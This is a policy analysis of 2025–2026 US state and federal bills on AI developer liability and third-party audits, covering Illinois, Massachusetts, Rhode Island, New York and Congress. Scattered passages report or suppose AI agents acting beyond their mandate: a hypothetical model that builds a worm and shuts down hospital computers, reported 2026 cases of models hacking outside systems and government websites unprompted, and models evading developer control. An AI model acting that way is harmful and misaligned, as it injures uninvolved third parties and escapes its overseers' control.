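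Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would have received near total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. He has a stake in the debate because he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he argued that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. A reader can reject strict liability and still accept his criticism that under SB 3444 the public would have given up a great deal in return for a summary. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

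At the April hearing, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, told senators that at least three leading companies had disclosed in their safety evaluations that their models might meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. In an ordinary negligence suit, such disclosures would help victims prove that the danger was foreseeable. Under SB 3444, a company could have published the same findings in its release report and used that report to qualify for protection. If the company had known that its safeguards were inadequate, victims could still have argued recklessness.

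Jarrett Catlin of the trade association TechNet warned at the same hearing that separate state laws create a patchwork and that Illinois might become a "compliance outlier" that some companies would leave. SB 3444 would have reduced duplicate paperwork by accepting compliance with other states' laws. But its liability shield would also have made Illinois an outlier, since neither California nor New York has such a shield for developers.

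### OpenAI disavows the shield

*It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) noted on May 15 that OpenAI had changed its position. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate that week, which Transformer obtained, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped coordinate safety rules and bring them closer to emerging national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she added, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

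This account is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's main operative provision, and the bill gave developers no other reason to publish anything. OpenAI had reportedly initiated the bill, and in April it told Wired that it supported the bill's approach. When Fortune reported the criticism of the shield on April 17, OpenAI did not distance itself from the provision in its published replies, but it did about a month later. The testimony is, however, consistent with the August 2025 letter, which had asked for common standards, not immunity. OpenAI may have cared mainly about the compliance routes and accepted the shield as a bonus.

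Transformer's Shakeel Hashim suggested that OpenAI might have gained a new appreciation of the dangers, or that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, might be "reading the room". A reader who commented on Miller's post offered another explanation, that lobbyists often file a bill with the best terms they can imagine to leave room for negotiation. An OpenAI spokesperson called getting legislation right an iterative process. No public document confirms any of these explanations.

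In her statement, Niedermeyer rejected the shield in this bill but did not rule out every future shield or endorse new liability for developers. In the same period, OpenAI announced its support for SB 315, a disclosure bill with outside audits. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said that clear rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and "accountability" were increasingly important, according to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. Anthropic also supported SB 315. Both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield and taken part in the private talks that shaped the Senate's package of AI bills.

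SB 3444 never received a recorded committee vote. The Senate repeatedly extended the committee deadline, the last time to May 22, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). On that day the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. It had not moved by July, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI's withdrawal may have hastened an already likely defeat. The bill can formally be revived until the legislature's term ends in January 2027, but Illinois has since enacted SB 315.

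## Outside audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

Before 2026, legislators had tried three times to make frontier developers hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the California and New York legislatures removed the audit clauses from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require these audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act. That month, the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter bill that would also require outsiders to assess the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, but only Anthropic supported the Massachusetts one.

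### The two Illinois bills

In April 2026 Anthropic backed SB 3261 as its alternative to SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits. According to Munis, SB 3261 would have required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan, and would have set up a system for telling legislators and the public about catastrophic risks. It would also have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

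This clause might have produced more lawsuits than any rule about catastrophes, given the suicide cases that families had already brought against OpenAI. Those families generally have to prove negligence or a defective product. Munis's summary of SB 3261 mentions no need to prove negligence, and if the bill didn't require it, the standard would have been close to strict liability. The clause on distress would also have helped families, since courts are often reluctant to award damages for distress without a physical injury.

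SB 315 as enacted does not appear to include the proposed liability for harm to children. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* lists the law's provisions as published safety frameworks, yearly audits, civil penalties and whistleblower protection, and mentions no such liability. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same limits as in New York.

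The Illinois law requires companies to have an independent third-party audit every year, and the results must be public. JURIST says only that the audits cover "safety issues". Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, says the Massachusetts proposal goes further than the Illinois law by reviewing the models themselves. The Illinois auditor's job is therefore probably to check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require.

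OpenAI said it endorsed SB 315 because clear rules are increasingly important, but that would justify supporting almost any AI safety bill. The bill's contents suggest a more specific reason. OpenAI already had to publish a framework in California, so the main new burden was a yearly audit, and endorsing the bill could also distance it from the shield in SB 3444. In August it recommended the Illinois audit to Massachusetts legislators, which suggests it found the terms acceptable. The bill's lack of liability for harm to children may also have mattered to OpenAI, which faced lawsuits over such harm, though it is not known to have given that as a reason.

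### How the Massachusetts text grew

Massachusetts legislators started from a near copy of California's SB 53. *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), based on a proposal by state senator Barry Finegold, had the same thresholds, four kinds of reportable incident and $1 million maximum penalty. It did not require developers to hire auditors.

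On June 22, 2026, the legislature's economic development committee added a much stronger version to a large spending package, H.5527. The trade associations that opposed it called it H 5227. The AI rules were in section 106 of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to Massachusetts winning global investment, talent, and innovation* (2026).

Section 106 closed some of the gaps in California's law. Its main duties applied to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The spending test would have covered a well-funded startup with no product. Developers had to report theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. But they still had to report loss of control only if it caused death or injury, so the section might not have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

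It also created a risk report, which large developers would have to update every 180 days. The report had to cover the models the company had released and any more capable ones it used internally. It also had to include enough information for the public to reach a conclusion about the danger similar to the one they would reach with all of the company's information. SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments.

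The House Ways and Means Committee then proposed a replacement for the whole package on July 6 (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). The replacement seems to have left out the AI rules, because the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have put them back. The House passed the package by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, according to the official history in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026), which does not record what happened to individual amendments.

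The Senate's draft included section 106, but apparently without the risk reports or outside checks. Senator Rush proposed adding them in an amendment that the Massachusetts Legislature (2026) printed on July 23. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that senators approved the package just after midnight on July 24 with AI regulations attached. Later descriptions of the Senate's text match the amendment, so the Senate almost certainly adopted it.

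On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's version of the package, and each chamber named three members to a conference committee to negotiate a common text. Two of the six, Finegold and Representative Carole Fiola, chaired the committee that had written the June version, which included audits and evaluations. The conference committee does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

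### Auditing the company and evaluating the model

Both Massachusetts texts contain a compliance audit and a separate evaluation. In the audit, an outsider compares the company's conduct with the law's requirements and the company's own framework. In the evaluation, an outsider judges how dangerous the models are and whether the safeguards are good enough.

In the example of the model that shut down hospital computers, a compliance auditor could catch the company that falsely reported an outside test. In the second version, the company promised no test and admitted that it had run none, so the auditor would have to report that it had complied. An evaluator could still report that the model was able to build a worm and that no independent party had tested the safeguards.

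The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The evaluator assesses each kind of catastrophic risk and reviews the company's risk report, which the audit does not cover. That review includes whether the report's reasoning is rigorous, whether the company's redactions are justified, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the conclusions. The auditor and evaluator are both entitled to see unredacted documents, and the evaluator also gets access to the company's most capable models. The auditor's and evaluator's reports are both made public, with redactions.

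The two texts differ on timing and independence:

| Subject | House committee text, June 2026 | Senate amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Every year, from July 1, 2027 | Every year, from January 1, 2027 |
| Evaluation of models | At least every 180 days, from July 1, 2027 | At least every 120 days, from January 1, 2027 |
| Extra subject for evaluators | None | Whether the models can automate AI research, and the risks of that |
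| Fees that depend on the findings | Banned for auditors | Banned for auditors and evaluators |
| Taking a job with the company afterwards | Evaluation staff must wait a year | No rule |
| Certificate of independence | Evaluators only; details of funding optional | Auditors and evaluators; details of funding compulsory |
| Attorney general's plan for evaluator standards | Within a year of the law taking effect | The same |

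Companies that first qualify as large developers later would get extra time under both texts.

Some accounts describe evaluations every six months and others every four because the House committee wrote in a 180-day interval and the Senate a 120-day one. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* used the Senate's figure.

The Senate's figure does not match the reporting schedule in its own text. Risk reports are still due every 180 days, and a company must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each one. If a company publishes on day 0 and day 180, it must engage one evaluator by day 30 and another between days 180 and 210. Those dates are at least 150 days apart, which is too long under the Senate's figure, so the company needs another evaluation in between. That makes about four evaluations a year, and every second one would review a risk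 report that an evaluator had already reviewed. A company could reduce this to three by publishing a new risk report every 120 days. The House committee's deadlines do match, requiring two reports and two evaluations a year.

In the hospital example, the worm struck four months after release. The Senate's interval would have required at least one evaluation in that time, while the House committee's might have required none. But the evaluator has up to 30 days after delivering a report to publish it, so the public might have learned of the danger too late under either interval.

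The House committee's text let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company failed to have its models evaluated, and a court order only to make the company comply with the chapter. The state could therefore force a company to hire an evaluator, but could not stop it from releasing a model, or make it withdraw one, solely because the evaluator's report was critical. Outside evaluation under these terms is a stronger form of disclosure, in which someone other than the developer describes the risk. It does not restore the ban on unreasonably dangerous models that the California and New York legislatures had once approved.

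### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree

Anthropic welcomed the Senate's vote. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, wrote on X that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety" while letting innovation continue (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the sponsors of SB 53, also supported the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said the supporters had written to the conference committee.

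Anthropic had been warier of outside checks in 2024, when it worried about auditors having to measure "reasonable care" under SB 1047. A Massachusetts evaluator's task would be even more open-ended, since the law would not define an acceptable level of risk. But a company found to have taken too little care under SB 1047 would have broken the law, while a Massachusetts company could receive a damning evaluation and still comply fully. This may be why Anthropic could accept the Massachusetts arrangement. It may also have helped that companies had by then spent two more years testing models for these dangers.

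OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and to Finegold on August 18 and 19. It asked Massachusetts to consider requiring yearly third-party audits, as Illinois does, and warned that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result". Shopifreaks reported that the company later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier.

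The complaint about fragmentation has some merit. Section 106 had no clause accepting an audit done for another state, so a company might have to pay for two reviews of nearly the same framework. Legislators could fix this without dropping any requirements by letting one audit count in both states where the requirements match. Illinois does not seem to require evaluations, so companies would not have to duplicate those. A federal system might not spare companies from outside checks, since the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would also require independent audits, according to *What They’re Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office.

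Two days after its last letter to Massachusetts, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing. Together, these requests show that OpenAI is willing to accept new duties for its own staff and a yearly outside audit, but not regular outside judgments of its models under state law. Yet before the Hugging Face hack in July, an outsider could have checked whether OpenAI's test environment was really isolated.

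Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and a company's compliance would be uncertain. It is right about the results. Two competent evaluators of the same model could disagree about how much it would help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody has settled how to measure this or how much help is too much. Google's point about compliance is weaker, because a developer can comply without passing the evaluation. It has to give an evaluator access, answer questions and have the evaluation done on time.

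### Do qualified auditors exist?

The trade associations had raised this problem before the Senate acted. On July 1, the day before a hearing on H.5527, CCIA (2026) and the Software and Information Industry Association wrote to the committee to oppose section 106. They argued that AI compliance auditors had no widely recognized certification standards, licensing structures or oversight bodies. They said Massachusetts would be making companies follow a process before it had built the infrastructure for it, and that the audits could become "process for process's sake".

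Parts of the letter do not match the bill. The associations gave the starting date as January 2027, but the date in the committee's text was July. They warned about the burden on small businesses and startups, although the audit applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. They also did not mention that the bill directed the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators, look into licensing them and help new organizations enter the field. The associations wanted the state to do much of this work before it required any audits, while the committee wanted both to happen at about the same time.

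Their central claim is still worth testing, and it applies very differently to the two checks. A compliance auditor does not need an agreed theory of AI safety, because it checks the company against the company's own framework and a list of documents and deadlines in the statute. Auditors in other industries routinely check whether a company has followed its written procedures. This auditor would also need technical help, and the bill required experience employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models, a demanding condition that firms can meet by hiring.

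The difficult cases would come from vague frameworks, as in the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI. A better standard for auditors would not have settled what OpenAI's wording meant. California's abandoned audit clause would at least have required auditors to list unclear passages, but neither Massachusetts text includes that requirement.

The objection is much stronger against the evaluations. An outside evaluator has to judge whether a safeguard would hold against a determined attacker, or whether a model might evade its developer's control, and there is no accepted method for doing so. Few people can do this, and many of them work for the developers. If six companies qualified, the House committee's text would require only 12 evaluations a year and the Senate's 18 to 24, but each would have to cover weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, and loss of control.

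The Senate made this problem worse, so the trade associations' complaint about the House committee's text applies more strongly to the later Senate text. The House committee's text required the attorney general to set standards within a year of the law taking effect. If the governor had signed it that summer, the standards would have been due at about the time the first evaluations began. The Senate scheduled the first evaluations six months earlier but still gave the attorney general a year, so evaluators might have worked for months before the state decided what qualified them.

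### Studying the question first

The associations proposed a study instead, citing new laws in Virginia and Connecticut. Virginia told a state department to examine whether it could create a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. The department must consider how large the risks are, whether objective measurements exist, what standards are available, what other states do and what oversight would cost. The associations wanted Massachusetts to find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would use, how to hold them accountable and whether they need licenses.

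These are reasonable questions, but Virginia is asking them about a wider range of AI products and harms than section 106 covers. Even if a study concluded that nobody can yet certify a medical or hiring system as safe, an auditor might still be able to check whether OpenAI or Google ran a test it had promised. The associations' argument is also partly out of date. Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 after they sent their letter, so developers now need compliance auditors whether or not Massachusetts requires them.

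Supporters of a mandate can reply that it has to come before the profession, because few firms will train specialists for a service that nobody has to buy. Companies can already invite outsiders to test their models, but they decide what those outsiders see, and they may turn away an evaluator who asks for too much. A mandate would guarantee evaluators both customers and access. The June text partly reflected this reasoning, pairing the duty with funding and other help for "nascent organizations seeking to become evaluators".

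The reply is convincing about demand but barely addresses speed. The audit clause cut from SB 53 would have given the market more than four years to grow. In Massachusetts, the House committee's version would have allowed about a year, and the Senate's barely five months. A hurried mandate could fill the field with firms that can meet the deadline but can't produce a good report. It would have been safer to start with the compliance audits and begin the evaluations only after the attorney general had published standards. By early December 2026, the Senate's starting date was less than a month away, so any agreement would probably have to change it.

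### Who pays the auditor

Under both Massachusetts texts, the developer would normally choose and pay its auditor and evaluator. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since one that reports serious failures may lose the next year's contract to a competitor known to be gentler. Standards can fall without bribery or lying, because companies can keep hiring the firms that cause them the least trouble. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also chose and paid the firms that rated them.

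The legislators tried to limit developers' financial influence over evaluators. The Senate text bans fees that depend on the findings, but an evaluator could still fear losing next year's work. Both texts also require evaluators to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, which is hard to reconcile with letting the developer pay them. In a market with perhaps half a dozen customers, one contract could make up a large share of a small evaluator's income. The texts allow payment at "reasonable market rates" but set no limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer.

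The one-year hiring ban in the House committee's text would have discouraged evaluators from going easy on a company they hoped to join. That risk is real because developers are among the field's main employers. The Senate's amendment has no such ban. Both texts let the attorney general rate evaluators, partly on their record of finding serious problems. Ratings would help the public decide which reports to trust, but a company could still hire an evaluator with a poor rating.

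Publishing the reports can help outsiders notice lenient work, since each report must explain how the company reached its conclusions about risk and whether the evaluator agrees. But outsiders may not be able to check much of what a report says, because developers can stop auditors and evaluators from copying documents or taking notes, and can make them read sensitive material on the company's premises. The Senate added only that these restrictions must be reasonable.

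Pooled funding would do the most to remove the conflict of interest. The attorney general could provide public money or arrange a common fund to pay evaluators, so that their income no longer came from the company they were judging. But the plan depends on the legislature appropriating money, and the developer may pay until a fund exists. Even with a fund, the developer would still choose the evaluator. Having the attorney general assign evaluators would remove the incentive to be lenient even if the company paid, but neither text allows this.

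## Bills that would make it easier to sue developers

Since 2025, legislators in several states and in Congress have proposed bills whose main purpose is to help injured people sue AI developers. None of the bills described here appears to have become law by early December 2026. Trade associations led the opposition to the state bills, while the leading developers seem to have said little in their own names.

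### Strict liability in Rhode Island and New York

Representative Lauren Carson introduced the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored the Senate version, S 0358. The bill used the same size thresholds as SB 1047 and also covered modified copies of such models. A developer would have been strictly liable for an injury if:

- the injured person was not using the model
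- the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it
- neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it

Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, a test that is hard to apply to software. The bill required courts to presume that an AI system had the necessary mental state if a person who acted the same way in similar circumstances would have had it. A developer could rebut the presumption with evidence, but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

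In the earlier example of the model that shut down hospital computers, the injured patients probably could have won under this bill, because they were not users and breaking into a hospital's network is a crime. They would not have had to prove that the missing safety test would have prevented the attack. The developer's best argument would have been that its customer should have expected trouble after telling a model to earn money and leaving it unattended. The bill would not have helped the victims of the gas attack in Chicago, because the extremist intended the harm, but they would still have had an ordinary negligence claim.

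The bill gave developers two defenses. They could show that the model had met the standard of care that applies to people doing the same work, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. If a hospital bought a scan-reading tool meant to outperform doctors, and it missed a tumor that a careful radiologist would also have missed, the patient could not have recovered damages from the developer.

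Gabriel Weil, the law professor who worked with legislators in both states, argued in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025) that existing law was inadequate. He said courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. After an AI accident, he expected them to ask only whether the developer had left out some established safety technique. If the existing techniques cannot make powerful models safe, a developer could use all of them, cause a disaster and owe nothing. He thought product liability would add little, because it covers only commercial sellers and its tests for faulty designs and warnings work much like negligence.

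The sponsors described the bill as narrow. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu said it dealt with accidents in which a system "does something harmful that the user never intended". The bill would not have required developers to publish, test or report anything.

Alex Bores introduced the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* in the New York State Assembly on June 9, 2025, three days before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Most of the wording in Bores's bill matches the Rhode Island bill, but it does not list modified copies among the models it covers. According to the Assembly's *A08833 Summary*, the bill had no co-sponsors and no Senate version. It was back in an Assembly committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

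### TechNet's objections and Carson's second attempt

TechNet (2025) objected that H 5224 treated models above a certain size as inherently dangerous, regardless of their use. It called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill did not define "user", leaving it unclear whether this meant a business that offers a model or the person typing into it. The complaint about the missing definition was fair, since the developer's liability depended on what the user could have anticipated.

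TechNet also repeated the warning from the SB 1047 and RAISE Act debates that developers would stop releasing large open models. The warning was mostly wrong about this bill, which excluded harm that a user or modifier intended or should have anticipated. It is more convincing in the narrower case where a stranger modified an open model in good faith and the model then did something criminal that nobody had expected. The original developer would then have had to pay for harm caused by a version it had never seen.

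In a letter that TechNet also signed, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) argued that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step. Businesses that deploy a model usually know more than its developer about how people use it. The coalition also cited Newsom's veto of "similar legislation" in California, but the comparison was weak, since Newsom had not objected to liability.

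Carson tried again a year later with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). The new version had no size threshold and let users sue as well as bystanders. It would have covered a student who fine-tuned a small model as well as OpenAI. TechNet (2026) now called the definition of a developer "overbroad", and its complaint about open models was stronger than before. It fought almost every other operative clause too:

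| Provision in H 8052 | TechNet's objection |
|---|---|
| Liability "regardless of the degree of care" | Removes the incentive to invest in safety |
| Presumption of a mental state | Treats software as if it had intentions, and makes intentional torts much easier to prove |
| Defense of meeting the human standard of care | No such standard exists for a model that performs thousands of different tasks |
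| Defense of a capabilities failure | Courts could not tell a failure from a wrong |
| Proof that the AI system caused the injury | Too hard to trace through training data, modifications and user inputs |

The first objection is the weakest, because a developer that must pay for accidents still has a financial reason to invest in safety. It would, however, lose the legal protection it now gets for reasonable precautions that fail. TechNet's point about the human standard of care is stronger. A court can ask how a careful radiologist reads a scan, but no human profession does everything a general-purpose model does. The difficulty of tracing causes would mainly hurt plaintiffs, who have to prove causation under any of these rules.

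TechNet asked for a negligence standard instead, with defenses for reasonable care, "state-of-the-art compliance" and following recognized safety frameworks. Negligence is already the default rule, so the proposal would have given plaintiffs no more than they had, and perhaps less if following a recognized framework became a complete defense. Weil's objection to negligence also applies here. If the state of the art is not good enough, a developer could comply with it fully and victims would still bear the loss.

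A clause in the 2026 bill would have helped developers considerably, though neither side seems to have drawn attention to it. The 2025 bill allowed its two defenses only against the new strict liability. The 2026 bill made them "absolute", including against claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose the maker of the scan-reading tool knew of an inexpensive fix for missed tumors and carelessly left it out. Today the patient could sue for negligence. Under H 8052, the maker could have defeated that suit by showing that the tool still did as well as a careful radiologist. The bill was meant to expand liability, but this clause would have partly shielded developers from it. The bill also applied these defenses to a "covered model" but no longer defined the term.

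The Rhode Island House Judiciary Committee held H 8052 for further study on March 26, 2026, according to BillTrack50, and the bill had no Senate version that year. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) listed it among the session's failures. Legislators did pass narrower laws on companion chatbots, AI in mental health treatment and the recording of medical visits.

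No leading developer is known to have written to the Rhode Island committee in its own name. A 2025 Maryland bill proposed civil and criminal liability for AI that causes injury or death. The General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the state bar association as opponents, but again no AI developer.

### Chatbot lawsuits and the AI LEAD Act

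Much of the early pressure in Congress came from families who said chatbots had harmed their children. Three parents testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, shortly before Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Its opening findings mention teenagers who died "after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot".

Families who bring such cases often sue under product liability law, and must first persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. The *Garcia* ruling helps them with claims about design, but it is a pretrial decision by one trial court, and other judges are free to disagree. The AI LEAD Act would end the dispute by declaring AI systems to be products. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make or assist decisions, with no minimum for computing power or revenue.

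Under the act, an injured person could bring four kinds of claim against a developer:

- **Defective design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiff does not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
- **Failure to warn.** The developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not give adequate warnings or instructions. It need not warn of obvious dangers, but the court must presume that a danger is not obvious to a child.
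- **Broken promise.** The developer made a specific claim about the product that was untrue, and this caused the harm.
- **Unreasonably dangerous product.** The product was defective when the developer released it, and the defect caused harm during foreseeable use or misuse. This is the strict liability claim, so the developer's care is no defense.

In a design claim, the court may infer a defect from the accident if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. This would help plaintiffs who cannot explain what happened inside a model. The "unreasonably dangerous" claim may help them more, because the act does not require proof of an alternative design for it. But the act does not define the term, so judges would have to decide how far the claim goes beyond negligence.

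The AI LEAD Act differs most clearly from the Rhode Island bills in how it treats misuse. The victims of the gas attack could have used the act to sue the developer, which had built a filter because it foresaw that kind of misuse. The act also has no equivalent of the shield in SB 3444. A product that breaks an applicable safety law counts as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. If the product complies, a court may consider that but need not excuse the developer. The act does not say whether a disclosure law like SB 53 would count as a safety law.

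| | Rhode Island, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The largest models and their copies | Any AI system | Almost any decision-making software |
| Who could sue | Injured non-users | Anyone injured | Individuals, groups of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general |
| Is the developer's care a defense? | No | No | Yes for design and warning claims, no for unreasonably dangerous products |
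| Could victims recover from the developer if a user intended the harm? | Not under the bill | Not under the bill | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable |
| Effect on existing tort claims | None | Two new complete defenses for developers | State law gives way only where it conflicts |

A company that merely licenses a model could normally be dismissed from the lawsuit if the model's developer was in court and could pay. The company would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, and it might be liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. This puts most of the responsibility on developers, where the Rhode Island coalition said it did not belong. The act also doesn't cover careless use of a model by a business that doesn't intentionally misuse it, so victims would have to sue over that under state law.

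The act also might not let companies sue, which matters for cyberattacks. It defines a "claimant" to include companies, but the clause on who may sue lists only officials, individuals and classes of individuals. In the hospital example, the patients could therefore sue, but the hospital might not be able to.

The final sections of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would give people four years to sue after they discover the harm and its cause, and would let states adopt stronger protections. The act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this clause could raise fairness and due process problems. Because a developer cannot redesign a product it has already released, the clause would compensate people for past harm but could not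 deter the mistakes that caused it.

Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. Durbin told the companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. In a one-page summary, also published by the committee, the sponsors stressed that the act does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems. This partly answers the complaint that regulators know too little to set technical rules, although a jury would still have to judge a design afterwards.

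Twelve organizations endorsed the act, including trial lawyers, parents' groups and Encode, which had sponsored SB 53. One AI company, Bria AI, also endorsed it, though an executive there saw the greatest value in clear development standards rather than "punishment after the fact". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not known to have taken a position. The act was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*.

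NetChoice (2026) objected to the same idea in an Illinois chatbot bill, HB 5044. It argued that AI outputs are "impossible to fully predict", unlike a defective brake pad, and that the state's fraud and negligence laws were enough. This objection has limited force against the AI LEAD Act's design and warning claims, which require a foreseeable risk, but it is stronger against the claim for unreasonably dangerous products. The senators apparently anticipated it, since their definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". They would make the developer pay for harm from unexpected behavior, on the view that the company chose to sell something it could not predict.

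State legislators also proposed narrower chatbot bills. New York's S 7263 would let people sue over certain kinds of professional advice from a chatbot. A company could not escape liability by disclosing that the chatbot is not human, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

### The Blackburn draft and the CLAIM Act

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. The draft would create "new, broad liability frameworks" for developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, and would also preempt state rules on AI, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. PYMNTS reported that Blackburn also proposed phasing out Section 230, the federal law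 that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

The draft would therefore have given developers a single national framework, which they had long wanted, but it would also have exposed them to new liability. No developer is known to have publicly accepted those terms or singled out the draft's liability title for criticism.

A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make it easier for "third parties" to sue when developers' AI agents cause harm, according to the summary of the CLAIM Act in Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. People outside the relationship between a developer and its customers have the strongest case for a new rule, since they never agreed to the developer's terms or chose to take the risk. Trahan released the draft on October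 7, 2026, the same day that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Rogue agents reach the Senate

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases, including the Hugging Face break-in, in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Legislators now had real rather than hypothetical cases of a model wronging an outsider.

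Hawley held a hearing on such attacks on September 30, as chair of a Senate homeland security subcommittee. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. If an agent crashes a hospital emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". By October 1 he and Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

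Hawley's plan, as announced, was milder than the AI LEAD Act he had co-sponsored a year earlier. It relied on recklessness, the standard that SB 3444 would have left in place. Hawley wanted to add liability rather than remove it, but a plaintiff who can already sue for negligence would gain little from a second claim that is harder to win. The criminal provisions might matter more.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that the common law was flexible enough to deal with new technology, and that the Federal Trade Commission could also act against unfair or deceptive practices. But he saw a problem with criminal hacking laws, which were written for human perpetrators and often require proof of intent. When an AI agent hacks a company without being told to, neither its developer nor its user may have intended a crime. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers,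 which would not require proof of intent.

Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. The company replied that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it wanted to work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI took no position on liability in the published reply. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more worried about losing ground to China. The Democrats present focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress could rely on voluntary commitments, a day after AI executives had signed one at the White House.

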